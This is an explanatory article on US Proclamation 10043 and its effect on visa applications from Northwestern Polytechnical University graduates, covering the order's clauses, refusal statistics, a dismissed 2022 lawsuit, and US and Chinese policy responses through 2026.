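# US Proclamation 10043 and visa refusals for graduates of Northwestern Polytechnical University

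## What does Proclamation 10043 say, and why does it reach NPU graduates?

Proclamation 10043 is a US presidential order that keeps certain Chinese graduate students and researchers out of the United States. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 May 2020, under the title *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers*, and it took effect three days later. It appears in some official documents as "Executive Order 10043". It applies to Chinese nationals who want to study or do research above undergraduate level and who have ties to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. The US government has not published a list of those organisations, but reported refusals are concentrated among graduates of a few universities, including Northwestern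 Polytechnical University (NPU) in Xi'an, which specialises in aircraft, spacecraft, ships and weapons.

The proclamation covers two classes of temporary visa: F visas for students and J visas for exchange visitors. *President Suspends Entry of Certain Students and Researchers From China*, by the law firm McCarter & English, lists physicians, professors, au pairs and trainees alongside researchers as J visa holders. The order applies only to people coming to study or do research, so it does not cover a Chinese au pair.

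### Military-civil fusion, the Seven Sons and NPU

For the Chinese government, military-civil fusion means the ability to switch national resources readily between military and civilian uses, as Thomas (2020) explained in *Trump Clamps Down on Chinese Grad Students and Researchers*. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2014 and took charge of the commission that oversees it in 2017, according to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's site. Private companies, state-owned enterprises, research institutes, universities and the armed forces take part. The US State Department says the strategy also involves exploiting foreign technology through talent recruitment, investment in private companies, intelligence gathering and "outright theft".

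Military-civil fusion is poorly defined. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a 2021 Georgetown University study by Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, found that US documents define it in different ways and that several Chinese government researchers were asking for a more formal definition in 2018. Chinese writers even cite the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US law on commercialising university research, as an example of American military-civil fusion, and a definition that broad would cover almost any research university.

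If the proclamation is read more narrowly, the Seven Sons of National Defence are the obvious candidates for coverage. They are NPU, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Zwetsloot and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises all seven. They are formally civilian, unlike the academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but many of their graduates go on to work for the military or for state-owned defence companies.

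NPU does a large share of that work. It was formed by merging several engineering institutions, including the air force engineering department of a PLA institute, according to *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a September 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee described NPU as China's top base for drone research and development. It counted 44 designated defence research areas there and 13 major defence laboratories, more laboratories than it listed for any other member of the Seven Sons. The committee wants tighter visa rules and chose its facts to support them, but US officials had singled out NPU long before the report.

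The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001), a Commerce Department rule of 14 May 2001, added NPU over missile concerns to the list of foreign bodies to which exports of US goods and technology need a licence. Under that rule, officials judge each application case by case and deny it if the export would contribute materially to missile proliferation. The rule at first exempted the least sensitive goods. In 2016 the department removed that exemption and extended the requirement to everything under the export regulations (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2016). Zwetsloot and colleagues date NPU's listing to 2012, which is eleven years too late. The University of Georgia's *Export Control* pages reproduce the entry with citations from 2001, 2010 and 2012, so 2012 is probably the year of an amendment.

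NPU's Entity List entry governs exports, and Proclamation 10043 does not mention the list. The entry is evidence of how the US government sees the university, but it has no legal effect on a graduate's visa. Few NPU graduates go to the United States to study. Of the 6,334 students who finished at NPU in 2019, 343 went abroad for further study, and Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that about 110 of those went to the United States.

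### The order, clause by clause

Trump began by declaring that Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property", meaning people who gather technology without being professional spies. He saw a high risk that those authorities would exploit anyone with past or present ties to the PLA. The bar is wider than this finding because it does not depend on a link to the PLA, so an NPU graduate who never worked on a military project can still fall under it.

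Trump relied mainly on two sections of the Immigration and Nationality Act for legal authority. Section 212(f) allows a president to keep out any group of foreigners whose arrival he judges "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, traces that power to 1952; earlier statutes had confined such restrictions to war or national emergency. Section 215(a) makes entry subject to rules and limits set by the president. The Supreme Court read Section 212(f) generously in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned Trump's earlier travel bans, and Thomas noted that the ruling left presidents with "broad discretion".

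This legal basis has a weakness, because section 212(f) concerns entry, while a visa only permits someone to travel to the border and ask to enter. The State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the rulebook for consular officers, nonetheless lists 212(f) among the legal grounds for refusing a visa. Judges have rejected similar reasoning in disputes over proclamations other than 10043. James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, held that the COVID-19 travel restrictions did not include restrictions on visas, according to the National Law Review's *State Department Cannot Stop Visa Adjudication Due to COVID-19 Travel Bans*. In 2025 another federal judge reached a similar conclusion about Trump's newer travel ban, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Judge rules State Department can't deny visas using Trump travel ban*.

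Section 1 contains the bar. It applies to a Chinese national who seeks to enter on an F or J visa to study or conduct research, "except for a student seeking to pursue undergraduate study", and who has one of four ties to a covered entity:

- funding from it, which counts only if the person receives it now;
- employment by it, now or at any time in the past;
- study at it, now or at any time in the past;
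- research at it or on its behalf, now or at any time in the past.

Trump used the present tense for funding ("receives funding") but included past employment, study and research ("has been employed by, studied at, or conducted research at"), so a past degree still counts, even one from 1995, but a past scholarship does not. A legal alert from the University of Massachusetts, UMass (2020), blurs this distinction by including people who "have been funded". Section 1 sets no minimum length of study, so, read literally, it covers someone who studied for a single term.

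The undergraduate exception covers applicants who are coming to the United States for undergraduate study. Earlier undergraduate study in China does not qualify an applicant for it, and is the tie that brings most NPU graduates under the proclamation.

Trump then defined military-civil fusion, for the purposes of the order, as actions by or at the behest of China to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" and build them into its military capabilities. That is much narrower than the Chinese strategy. A university that designed drones for the PLA using only Chinese technology would be practising military-civil fusion in the Chinese sense, but would meet this definition only if it also supported taking technology from abroad. An NPU graduate could reasonably argue that the government has to show that the university supported taking foreign technology, not just that it took part in China's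 strategy.

Graduates who dispute a refusal have difficulty finding anyone obliged to hear them. Section 3 gives the Secretary of State, or a designee, "sole discretion" to identify the people the order covers, using standards the Secretary sets. Section 7 adds the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

Section 2 has seven exemptions. Four depend on who the person is: lawful permanent residents; spouses of US citizens or permanent residents; members of the US armed forces and their spouses and children; and people whom the United States must admit under the United Nations Headquarters Agreement or another treaty. The other three require a decision by officials. The Secretaries of State and Homeland Security may determine that a field of study involves information that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion. They or their designees may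 also find that a person's entry would further important law enforcement objectives, on the Attorney General's recommendation, or that it would be in the national interest. In August 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken delegated the national-interest power to the Assistant Secretary for Consular Affairs (*Delegation of Authority Under Presidential Proclamation (PP) 10043*, Federal Register, 2021). Section 2 does not affect asylum.

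The proclamation stays in force until a president terminates it. In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP still listed it among existing powers for denying visas and asked Congress to write it into statute.

In section 6, Trump also instructed the Secretary of State to consider revoking the F and J visas of people already in the country who meet the same criteria. Revocation does not by itself end a student's lawful stay, as Law and Border points out, but a student who leaves needs a new visa to return. The Department of Homeland Security enforces the order at the border, so even an issued visa does not guarantee entry.

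### What the government keeps to itself

Most cases depend on whether the Chinese institution is a covered entity and whether the American course is in an exempt field, and applicants cannot look up either. State Department officials confirmed in 2020 that a refusal requires both a covered entity and a field of concern, according to USC's *White House Issues Presidential Proclamation Barring Visas and Entry* (2020), a notice to the university's international students.

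Consular officers also have guidance on the proclamation in the Foreign Affairs Manual (9 FAM 302.14-12). According to Law and Border, which cites that section, the two secretaries have determined that certain fields are exempt but have not announced which, and the State Department has not announced the covered entities. Zwetsloot and colleagues suspect that the secrecy is deliberate, since a published list would help the Chinese government work around the proclamation.

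Outsiders have had to guess which universities the proclamation covers, and their guesses differ by an order of magnitude. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed eleven: the Seven Sons and four others on the Entity List. UMass warns that graduates of universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are more likely to have trouble, as are holders of China Scholarship Council awards, the state grants for study abroad. More than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for classified weapons research, according to a State Department paper quoted by Law and Border. If that were the test, Tsinghua and Peking University could be covered too. NPU belongs to all of these groups of universities. It is one of the Seven Sons, it answers to that ministry, and it had been on the Entity List for 19 years when Trump signed the order.

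*Students hit out at US visa refusals*, a 2021 article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a consular note that gave "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology" as the reason for refusing a visa. One student told the newspaper that another student's visa had been revoked over a high school affiliated to NPU. That account is second-hand. If true, it implies a very broad reading of "studied at", since an affiliated school is not the university itself.

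The government has given only examples of the fields the proclamation covers. A State Department fact sheet lists quantum computing, big data, semiconductors, 5G, advanced nuclear technology, aerospace and artificial intelligence, but describes the list as incomplete. Zwetsloot and colleagues reviewed lists of technologies relevant to military-civil fusion and found them so broad that any science or engineering subject might count. They also found that 95 percent of the US doctoral students who had come from Seven Sons or Entity List universities were in such subjects. If their reading is right, the field exemption would apply to very few of those students.

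### A worked example

For example, a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from NPU is admitted to a US PhD program in the same subject and applies for an F visa. The first half of section 1 covers her because a PhD is not undergraduate study. She also "studied at" NPU, which the Secretary of State almost certainly counts as a covered entity. The field exemption doesn't apply because aerospace is on the fact sheet, and she has no American spouse, green card or military service to exempt her. The officer therefore refuses the visa under section 212(f). According to USC, State Department officials said in 2020 that applicants would learn this at the interview rather than after administrative processing, the further checks that often involve other agencies.

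The entry ban does not depend on a graduate's own conduct. The White House had promised that the measure would not affect students who come "for legitimate reasons", but Law and Border correctly objects that section 1 contains no such test. Leaving NPU off the visa form would make matters worse, because the order makes anyone who gets round it by fraud or wilful misrepresentation a priority for removal.

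*She switches to a field with no military use.* If she is going to study medieval literature, the exemption should apply and her NPU degree should no longer matter. She cannot confirm this before the interview, because the list of exempt fields is secret. A borderline subject is riskier because work in a sensitive field can trigger administrative processing, as WashU warns international students. If the delay is long enough, she could lose her place even if the visa is eventually approved.

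An NPU graduate who is married to a US citizen is automatically exempt from the proclamation, whatever her field. But a consular officer can still refuse her an F visa on ordinary grounds, including the presumption that applicants for temporary visas intend to stay in the US, and having an American husband does not help her overcome that presumption. Marriage to a Chinese student on an F visa would not exempt her from the proclamation.

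If she instead applied for an H-1B, a work visa for skilled employees, Proclamation 10043 would not apply to her, because it covers only F and J visas. She could take a research job in the same laboratory, on the same project. But an officer who has reason to believe that she is coming to break export law can still refuse her under a separate section of the immigration act, whatever visa she applies for.

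*She is still at NPU and wants a semester as an exchange undergraduate.* She has a current tie to NPU and intends to study engineering, but the order does not apply because she is "seeking to pursue undergraduate study". An officer might decide that it does apply if the exchange consisted of research in a professor's laboratory, with no undergraduate course attached. Once she graduates from NPU and applies for the PhD, the exception no longer covers her and she is in the same position as in the first case.

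## Who has been refused, and what could they do about it?

The US government does not break down visa refusals by university, so no official figure exists for NPU. Consular officers refused almost 2,000 applications in total under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021, the only full year with a separate count. The State Department also revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months of the proclamation. Most refusals that students have reported involve eight universities, including NPU. Few applicants have got a refusal reversed, and in June 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the lawsuit that some applicants had brought.

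### Refusals and revocations

The State Department began by revoking visas it had already issued, and had revoked more than 1,000 by September 2020, Reuters reported at the time. The department did not say how many more it expected to revoke or refuse, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues.

Refusals were rare at first because hardly anyone could get an interview. US consulates had stopped routine visa work in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and only began to reopen in July. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, an annual table of the legal grounds for refusing visas, shows 107 findings of ineligibility under the proclamation for the fiscal year that ended in September 2020. Law and Border, citing the department's statistics, gives 1,964 for the following year.

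| Fiscal year (October to September) | Findings against applicants for temporary visas | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | Proclamation 10043, from June | State Department |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Proclamation 10043 | Law and Border |
| 2022 | 1,764 | All proclamations under section 212(f) | State Department |
| 2023 | 1,209 | All proclamations under section 212(f) | State Department |
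| 2024 | 1,102 | All proclamations under section 212(f) | State Department |

The department counts applications, so someone refused twice appears twice. These tables exclude revocations. Adding the 1,000 revocations to the 1,964 refusals would give the number of decisions, not people, because a student whose visa was revoked in 2020 and who was refused a new one in 2021 would be in both figures.

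From 2022 the tables have no row for Proclamation 10043. Rows for several other Trump-era entry bans had also gone, but those bans had ended, while this one was still in force. Refusals under the proclamation are probably now counted in the general row for section 212(f), though the department does not say so. If they are, that row's figures from 2022 onwards are upper limits for these refusals, which fell by at least 44 percent between 2021 and 2024. Such a fall would not necessarily mean that officers had become more lenient, because graduates of the affected universities may have stopped applying.

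Unofficial counts from the summer of 2021 are much rougher. Chinese state media counted more than 500 refused graduate students, according to Caixin Global's *The impact of US ban on Chinese researchers on international study plans* (2021). A student who called himself Kerry told China Daily that the number could exceed 2,000, because five WeChat groups for "10043 students" had each reached the limit of 500 members. Some people may have joined more than one group, and membership doesn't prove a refusal.

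### Where the estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 comes from

Press reports usually say that the proclamation affects 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The New York Times and Reuters published that range in 2020, citing unnamed officials. *Assessing Chinese Reactions to New U.S. Visa Policies*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that the State Department had not confirmed the range. Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET made their own estimate in 2021.

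Zwetsloot and colleagues looked at the eleven universities they thought the proclamation was most likely to cover, using the universities' own reports on what their graduates do next. The eleven had 86,109 graduates in 2019. Of these, 8,779 went abroad for further study, about 2,847 of them to the United States. Four universities, including NPU, did not report how many went to the United States, so the researchers assumed that 32 percent of their graduates who went abroad did, the average at the other seven. Almost half of the 2,847 is estimated this way. The share at those seven ranged from 19 to 47 percent, so NPU's true number could easily be as low as 65 or as high as 160, rather than the estimated 110.

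The researchers treated this total, rounded to 2,850, as a minimum because it leaves out people who took a job between degrees and people the proclamation covers because of a former employer or only because of a Chinese government scholarship. To reach 3,000 to 5,000, they assumed that such groups add 150 to 2,150 people a year. They had no data on their size and called the result a low-confidence estimate. The top of the range is close to a guess. It matches the officials' figure, but the researchers already knew that figure, so the match is weak confirmation.

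CSET's percentages come from dividing the same 3,000 to 5,000 students by different totals:

- 9 to 15 percent of the roughly 34,500 Chinese students who start US graduate programs each year;
- 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 18,700 who start graduate programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM);
- about 1 percent of all 370,000 Chinese students in the United States, the comparison that US officials preferred.

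None of these figures is a share of applicants. Law and Border describes the 9 to 15 percent as a share of graduate students "seeking visas", but CSET divided by new enrolments, and more people apply than enrol. Officials on both sides chose the denominator that suited them. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Jiang, Cao and Liu (2021, *做好“打持久战”准备!被拒签中国留学生群体准备起诉美政府*) quoted a US embassy spokesperson who put the affected share of students and visiting scholars below 2 percent. China's foreign ministry answered with 16 to 27 percent, as though that were a share of everyone planning to study in the United States.

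The STEM percentage is probably too high in any case. The Chinese employment reports count graduates going abroad in every subject, so CSET divided students in all fields by students in STEM alone. The error is small for PhD students, nearly all of whom are in STEM, but the researchers think about three-quarters of the affected students are on master's courses, where less than half of all Chinese students are in STEM. The STEM share is presumably higher among engineering graduates, though the reports do not give it.

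The 1,964 refusals in fiscal 2021 are about two-thirds of CSET's minimum estimate, but the two figures are compatible because they cover different groups. CSET counts people as "blocked" if they would have applied but for the proclamation, and thinks they may be most of those affected. The official count includes only people who applied, but it also includes visiting researchers, whom CSET left out for lack of data.

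### Eight universities, and the evidence on NPU

In June 2021 the Chinese magazine Caijing reported on a survey of 310 students. Most of those who had been refused visas came from eight universities: the Seven Sons and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The rest had funding from the China Scholarship Council. It is unclear who ran the survey or how they found respondents. They probably recruited through the students' own WeChat groups, which would have reached mostly people from universities already well represented there and missed those who had quietly gone elsewhere. The survey is reasonable evidence that officers refuse graduates of these eight universities, but weak evidence that they rarely refuse anyone else. Reports from late 2026 suggest that officers have since begun refusing a wider group.

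Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern among about 1,100 students who planned to sue, more than 80 percent of whom came from eight universities. Many of the same students may have answered the survey, so this is not an independent check. The article correctly includes NPU among the Seven Sons, but it also wrongly includes Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and leaves out Harbin Engineering University and Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

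A China Scholarship Council scholarship alone probably does not always lead to a refusal. The council supports 26,000 or more students in the United States each year, according to Law and Border, which says only that some recipients report denials. If officers had refused every new recipient, the total for 2021 would probably have been well above 1,964.

The survey's eight universities are a subset of CSET's eleven. The other three, Sichuan University, Tianjin University and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, sent about 855 graduates to the United States in 2019. Without them, CSET's minimum falls from 2,847 to 1,992, close to the 1,964 refusals of 2021. Some of that closeness is luck, because the two figures were calculated so differently. But it is consistent with officers working from a list of about eight universities rather than the whole Entity List, which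 already included Sichuan University when Trump signed the order.

The same arithmetic gives a rough guess of about 110 refusals of NPU graduates in fiscal 2021, assuming officers refused graduates of the eight universities in proportion to how many used to go to the United States. NPU would then account for a small part of the total, which is consistent with doctoral data. Of the Chinese citizens who earned US PhDs in 2017, 25 had a first degree from NPU, compared with 100 from Beihang and 92 from Harbin Institute of Technology.

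Very few cases from NPU are documented. The closest is a second-hand report in China Daily that a visa was revoked over an NPU-affiliated high school. Xu Weng, who had been admitted to a Duke University PhD in electrical and computer engineering, wrote in the Duke Chronicle's *The personal damages of Proclamation 10043* about holding degrees from two of the eight universities, without naming them. The case that officers refuse NPU graduates therefore rests on the university's place in the survey and in the students' accounts, and on its similarity to universities with better-documented refusals.

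### What happens to applicants

The best-documented refusals are of graduates of Harbin Institute of Technology. One student's refusal sheet had a handwritten consular note naming the institute, and other sheets read "Today's decision cannot be appealed", China Daily reported. Students called these refusals "instant denial". One man said the officer printed the sheet as soon as he answered "Where did you graduate from?".

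Officers seem to give little weight to how old or slight the tie was. Kerry had attended the Harbin institute seven years earlier. An officer refused him even though he had a full scholarship for a doctorate at the University of California, Davis, and his future supervisor had promised in writing to monitor all his research. China Daily reported that another student was refused because of a short exchange at the institute, which he had listed on his application, assuming that only full enrolment mattered. These cases support the literal reading of "studied at", in which a single term is enough.

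Some reported refusals appear to go beyond the proclamation's text, which covers people coming to study or do research. The man who described the printed sheet had applied twice for an F-2 visa, which is for the spouses and children of students. He wanted to join his wife, a postdoctoral researcher in California, and look after their two children, not to study or do research himself. He believed his Harbin degree was the reason for refusal, but he did not describe a note confirming it. Times Higher Education's *Chinese students accused of ‘military ties’ lobby to re-enter US* (2021) reports that students of linguistics and graphic design were also refused. If they were refused under the proclamation, either the secret list of exempt fields is very short or officers do not always apply it.

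Students already in the United States risked being unable to return if they visited home. One man halfway through an American doctorate went to China in 2019 to see his family and could not get back. He told Times Higher Education that the problem was the college he had chosen more than ten years earlier, which was not one of the Seven Sons. He was taking courses online and had asked friends to close down his apartment. The PIE News also described a fifth-year PhD student working on artificial intelligence in transport, who had lived in the United States since 2018 and had to continue remotely after visiting her family.

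A visa can be cancelled even after it is issued. Weng put off starting the PhD twice, then applied in Singapore and received a visa after a month of administrative processing. Two months later, the embassy phoned to cancel it because of the proclamation. State Department officials said in 2020 that applicants would learn of a refusal at the interview, which does not fit Weng's case.

An applicant can try again with new evidence. The State Department explains in the notes to its tables that someone can overcome a refusal by showing that the legal ground does not apply, or by obtaining a waiver or other relief. This rarely happens. The department recorded three refusals overcome under the proclamation in fiscal 2020, against 107 findings, and 48 under all section 212(f) proclamations together in fiscal 2024, against 1,102 findings. An NPU graduate has little new evidence to offer, because she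 cannot change where she studied.

### The campaign

Students began to organise in May 2021, when US consulates resumed student visa interviews and refusals became common. They started a group called Academics No Borders, met embassy officials informally and promoted slogans such as "students are not thieves" on Chinese social media. About 550 of them wrote to 50 American universities, asking for public support, online teaching in the autumn, deferred places and help with a lawsuit. More than half of the universities replied, according to Jiang and colleagues, but none agreed to join the students in court. Cornell wrote to Secretary of State Blinken about the refusals.

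The students expected a lawsuit to cost between $500,000 and $1 million and to take from six months to several years. Jiang and colleagues reported that they had raised $300,000 by July 2021, but Weng, writing a year later, put the figure at $150,000. An immigration lawyer quoted in the Global Times article thought the students would struggle to win. He added that the government had little political reason to act for a group of 3,000 to 5,000 people a year.

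### The lawsuit and its dismissal

The students sued on 27 June 2022 in the federal court for the Central District of Illinois. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt PhD candidate joins lawsuit against restrictive immigration law* (2022) described the case as a class action with 18 plaintiffs, supported by student volunteers at several universities. Ferguson's *Ill. Professor, Students Can't Halt Chinese Student Visa Ban* (2022) reported that one plaintiff was a professor at an Illinois university. Weng wrote that the group had spent about six months looking for lawyers and for professors willing to be plaintiffs. A plaintiff inside the United States can help in such a case, because American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's visa decision, with only narrow exceptions when the decision affects the rights of someone in the country.

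The plaintiffs first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have stopped the government from applying the proclamation during the case. Weng hoped for one within two to four weeks, in time for the autumn semester. The docket published by PacerMonitor (2022) shows that this was unrealistic. Judge Colin Bruce gave the government 30 days to respond after receiving the papers. In August the plaintiffs asked him to set a deadline for the response. He denied their motion but gave the government until 24 August. He refused the restraining order on 20 October, when the semester was well under way.

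The government then asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs had no valid legal claim. In November, after one plaintiff had withdrawn, the others filed an amended complaint, and the government renewed its request in January 2023. The plaintiffs had also begun to demand evidence from the government. In April a magistrate judge paused that process until Bruce had decided whether the case could continue, so the government did not have to hand over any records about how it chose universities or fields.

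Bruce dismissed the case on 22 June 2023 in a 24-page order. Varona (2023) reports in *Trump's China Directive Found To Support, Not Supplant, INA* that his main finding was that the proclamation did not conflict with immigration law. Congress set its own grounds for refusing visas in the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA), and the ground for suspected export-law violations depends on what the officer believes about the applicant's purpose. The finding that the proclamation supports the act rules out the argument that the president may not replace that test with one based on where somebody studied. It is also consistent with *Trump v. Hawaii*, in which the Supreme Court said that section 212(f) lets a president add restrictions to those that Congress has written.

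The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. Judges normally dismiss without prejudice when they lack jurisdiction, so Bruce probably rejected at least the central claims on their merits. The docket lists no appeal and no request for class certification, which lets a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Without certification, the judgment binds only the people who sued, and an NPU graduate who was not among them could still bring her own case. She would need a court willing to disagree with Bruce's ruling, which other judges may follow but do not have to.

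## How have Washington and Beijing handled the policy since 2020?

Joe Biden kept Proclamation 10043 in force for his whole term, and Trump has kept it since returning to office in January 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP accused the Biden administration of failing to enforce it, but consular officers refused well over a thousand visas under it while Biden was president. Trump's second administration has added broader checks on Chinese students, and unconfirmed reports suggest officers have applied the proclamation to graduates of more universities since November 2026. The Chinese government has protested the proclamation since 2020 without winning any known change to it.

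### Biden keeps the order

Biden revoked several of Trump's other entry bans soon after taking office in January 2021, but he kept Proclamation 10043. His officials mostly defended it by saying that it affected few people. They also said that Chinese students in general were welcome, which was little help to engineers from NPU. Ethan Rosenzweig, a State Department official, told reporters in November 2022 that the administration had been "very clear" about this welcome, according to China Daily's *Students from China welcome at US colleges*.

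American universities wanted to know whom the proclamation covered. The first Trump administration had briefed their associations in 2020 and promised to define it narrowly. When consulates in China resumed student interviews in May 2021, the associations heard "troubling reports" that officers were applying it very broadly. On 10 June 2021 the American Council on Education, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and 39 other associations asked the State Department for a new briefing, according to an AAU announcement. They did not ask Biden to revoke the proclamation, and they told the department that they did not want anyone on campus who posed serious security concerns.

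The department briefed the associations again after Biden took office, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this. Sarah Spreitzer, who handles government relations at the American Council on Education, told The PIE News that officials had said they planned to keep the proclamation for the time being and that it affected less than 1 percent of graduate students applying for US visas. They would not share the lists of fields and organisations, which they called a national security matter. Spreitzer also said that consulates could waive the proclamation in the national interest. Few applicants seem to have benefited, since only 47 overcame a refusal in fiscal 2021, whether by waiver or another route.

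The figure of less than 1 percent cannot be a share of Chinese applicants if it refers to a year like fiscal 2021. The 1,964 refusals that year would be less than 1 percent only if there had been more than 196,000 Chinese graduate applicants, over five times the number who start US graduate programs in a typical year. Officials may have been counting graduate applicants from every country. If so, the figure was accurate but almost useless to Chinese applicants trying to judge their own chances.

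### Protests from Beijing, and trouble at the border

In 2020 the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the American measures against Chinese students political persecution and racial discrimination. It protested again once refusals became common. On 6 July 2021 its spokesman Zhao Lijian said that China had lodged a formal diplomatic complaint, according to Caixin Global's *China urges US to reconsider alleged visa denials* (2021). Zhao asked the United States to correct its mistakes and reconsider the students' applications.

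Another spokesman, Wang Wenbin, discussed the policy three days later, after US officials had played down the number of applicants affected. *Foreign Ministry calls for US to end restrictions on Chinese students* (Mo, 2021) reports that Wang accused the Biden administration of promising openness while continuing a "discriminatory presidential order", and urged the United States to lift its "unjustifiable restrictions". The article mentions no threat to retaliate.

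By 2024 the Chinese government was also complaining about the treatment of students who already had visas. 环球时报, the Chinese edition of the Global Times, described a student who spent 50 hours at Dulles airport near Washington in December 2023. The student said officers interrogated and searched them and held them alone for 12 hours. The student then paid $3,700 for a one-way ticket to Beijing.

Wang said that the United States had "repeatedly interrogated, harassed and deported Chinese students" and named Proclamation 10043 as part of the problem. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, rated his statement "misleading" in *US Does Not Unfairly Target Chinese Students Entering the Country*.

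Neither state-funded outlet is neutral, but there is better evidence that border officers were enforcing the proclamation. In an August 2024 update to its notice *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), Boston University warned students of reported cases in which officers had taken students aside, questioned them about activities the proclamation addresses, refused some of them entry and revoked every valid visa in their passports. Students thought the officers were relying on earlier enrolment or project work at certain Chinese universities, which they could find in a résumé or on a phone. The university had lobbied against the proclamation and was passing on students' accounts, but it also told students that many of them were still getting visas. It gave no number for the border cases, so the warning doesn't show how often they happened.

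环球时报 also claimed, citing incomplete statistics, that the United States had refused or sent back more than 5,000 Chinese students and scholars in a little over three years. That number is plausible but probably near the upper limit for refusals. The State Department's figures for fiscal 2020 to 2023 add up to 5,044, which probably includes some refusals under other proclamations but no revocations or people turned away at the border.

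### Rubio's announcement in May 2025

Trump's second administration at first went much further than the proclamation. Jauregui-Volpe reports in *Trump Administration Further Restricts Foreign Students’ Ability to Come* that in late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, among them students in what he called critical fields and anyone linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Rubio also promised closer checks on future applicants from China. Around the same time, he reportedly ordered consulates to stop scheduling interviews for students of all nationalities so that the State Department could prepare to examine more applicants' social media.

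Rubio's announcement did not require a tie to a covered entity or exempt undergraduates, the proclamation's two main limits. An undergraduate with no link to NPU or any similar university could have lost a visa just for studying physics. The announcement also covered students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party, and a great many students have some connection because the party has about 100 million members.

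American universities were at first more worried about the pause in visa interviews. On 30 May the American Council on Education (2025) and other associations wrote to Rubio that students already admitted for the summer and autumn might not arrive in time. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the US government was using ideology and national security as pretexts, and that China had protested.

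Trump soon contradicted Rubio. After trade talks with China in June 2025, he wrote that Chinese students would be able to use American universities, and in August he spoke of letting in 600,000 of them. The mass revocation Rubio had seemed to promise did not follow, though the State Department appears never to have published how many Chinese students had their visas revoked because of his announcement. Trump left Proclamation 10043 in place.

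The closer checks remained in place. When consulates resumed interviews on 18 June 2025, they required applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media accounts public for officers to read, according to Phoenix TV's *中国学生留美困局* (2026). Zeng (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the United States issued 40,034 F-1 visas, the main type of student visa, to Chinese students between May and August 2025, down 34 percent from 61,075 in the same months of 2024.

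Little of that fall can be due to Proclamation 10043, which was already in force in 2024. Consulates lost about three weeks of their busiest season to the pause in interviews, and some students probably decided not to apply. Fewer students came from other countries too. AAU's *Policy actions against international students* (2026) cites federal data showing 17 percent fewer new international students of all nationalities in 2025–26. In a separate measure, the administration tried to limit student stays to four years at a time, but a federal judge struck it down in November 2026, according to China News Service (2026).

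### Did Biden fail to enforce the ban?

In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *From Ph.D. to PLA*, which accuses the Biden administration of "four years of inaction" on visas. The committee had asked Carnegie Mellon, Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Maryland, Purdue, Southern California and Stanford where their Chinese students had previously studied. Each university had students from at least four of the Seven Sons. The committee said these included graduate students, "precisely the category" Trump had meant to keep out, and concluded that Biden's officials had not enforced the order.

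But a graduate of one of the Seven Sons can be at an American university in 2025 without anyone having ignored the proclamation:

- She may have arrived before June 2020. Someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2019 could easily still have been working on it five years later, although a master's student could not.
- An exemption may cover her, for example because her field is exempt or because her husband is American.
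- She may hold a status other than an F or J visa. The spouse of an H-1B worker can study in the United States, and so can a permanent resident.

The committee did not say how many of these students there were, and one is enough to put a Chinese university on its lists. It also published no entry dates, visa types or fields of study for them, so readers cannot tell from its report how many the proclamation should have stopped.

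The refusal figures also contradict the claim of inaction. Biden had been in office for more than three months when student interviews in China resumed, so his administration was probably responsible for most of the refusals recorded in fiscal 2021. Students kept reporting refusals in later years, as Boston University's notice shows. The committee mentions the 1,000 visas that the first Trump administration revoked, but none of these refusals.

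The committee may still be right that enforcement was incomplete. Officers could have missed a degree that an applicant left off the form, or the State Department could have been generous in exempting fields of study. To show this, the committee would need the visa records of the students it found, which the department holds.

Its evidence on NPU is even more limited. NPU appears in the committee's lists for Illinois, Maryland, Purdue and Southern California, but not for Carnegie Mellon or Stanford. Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology and Harbin Institute of Technology appear in all six. Each of the four US universities therefore had at least one student who had attended NPU, but the total could be four people or several hundred. The committee calls its lists "not exhaustive", so Carnegie Mellon and Stanford may also have had NPU alumni.

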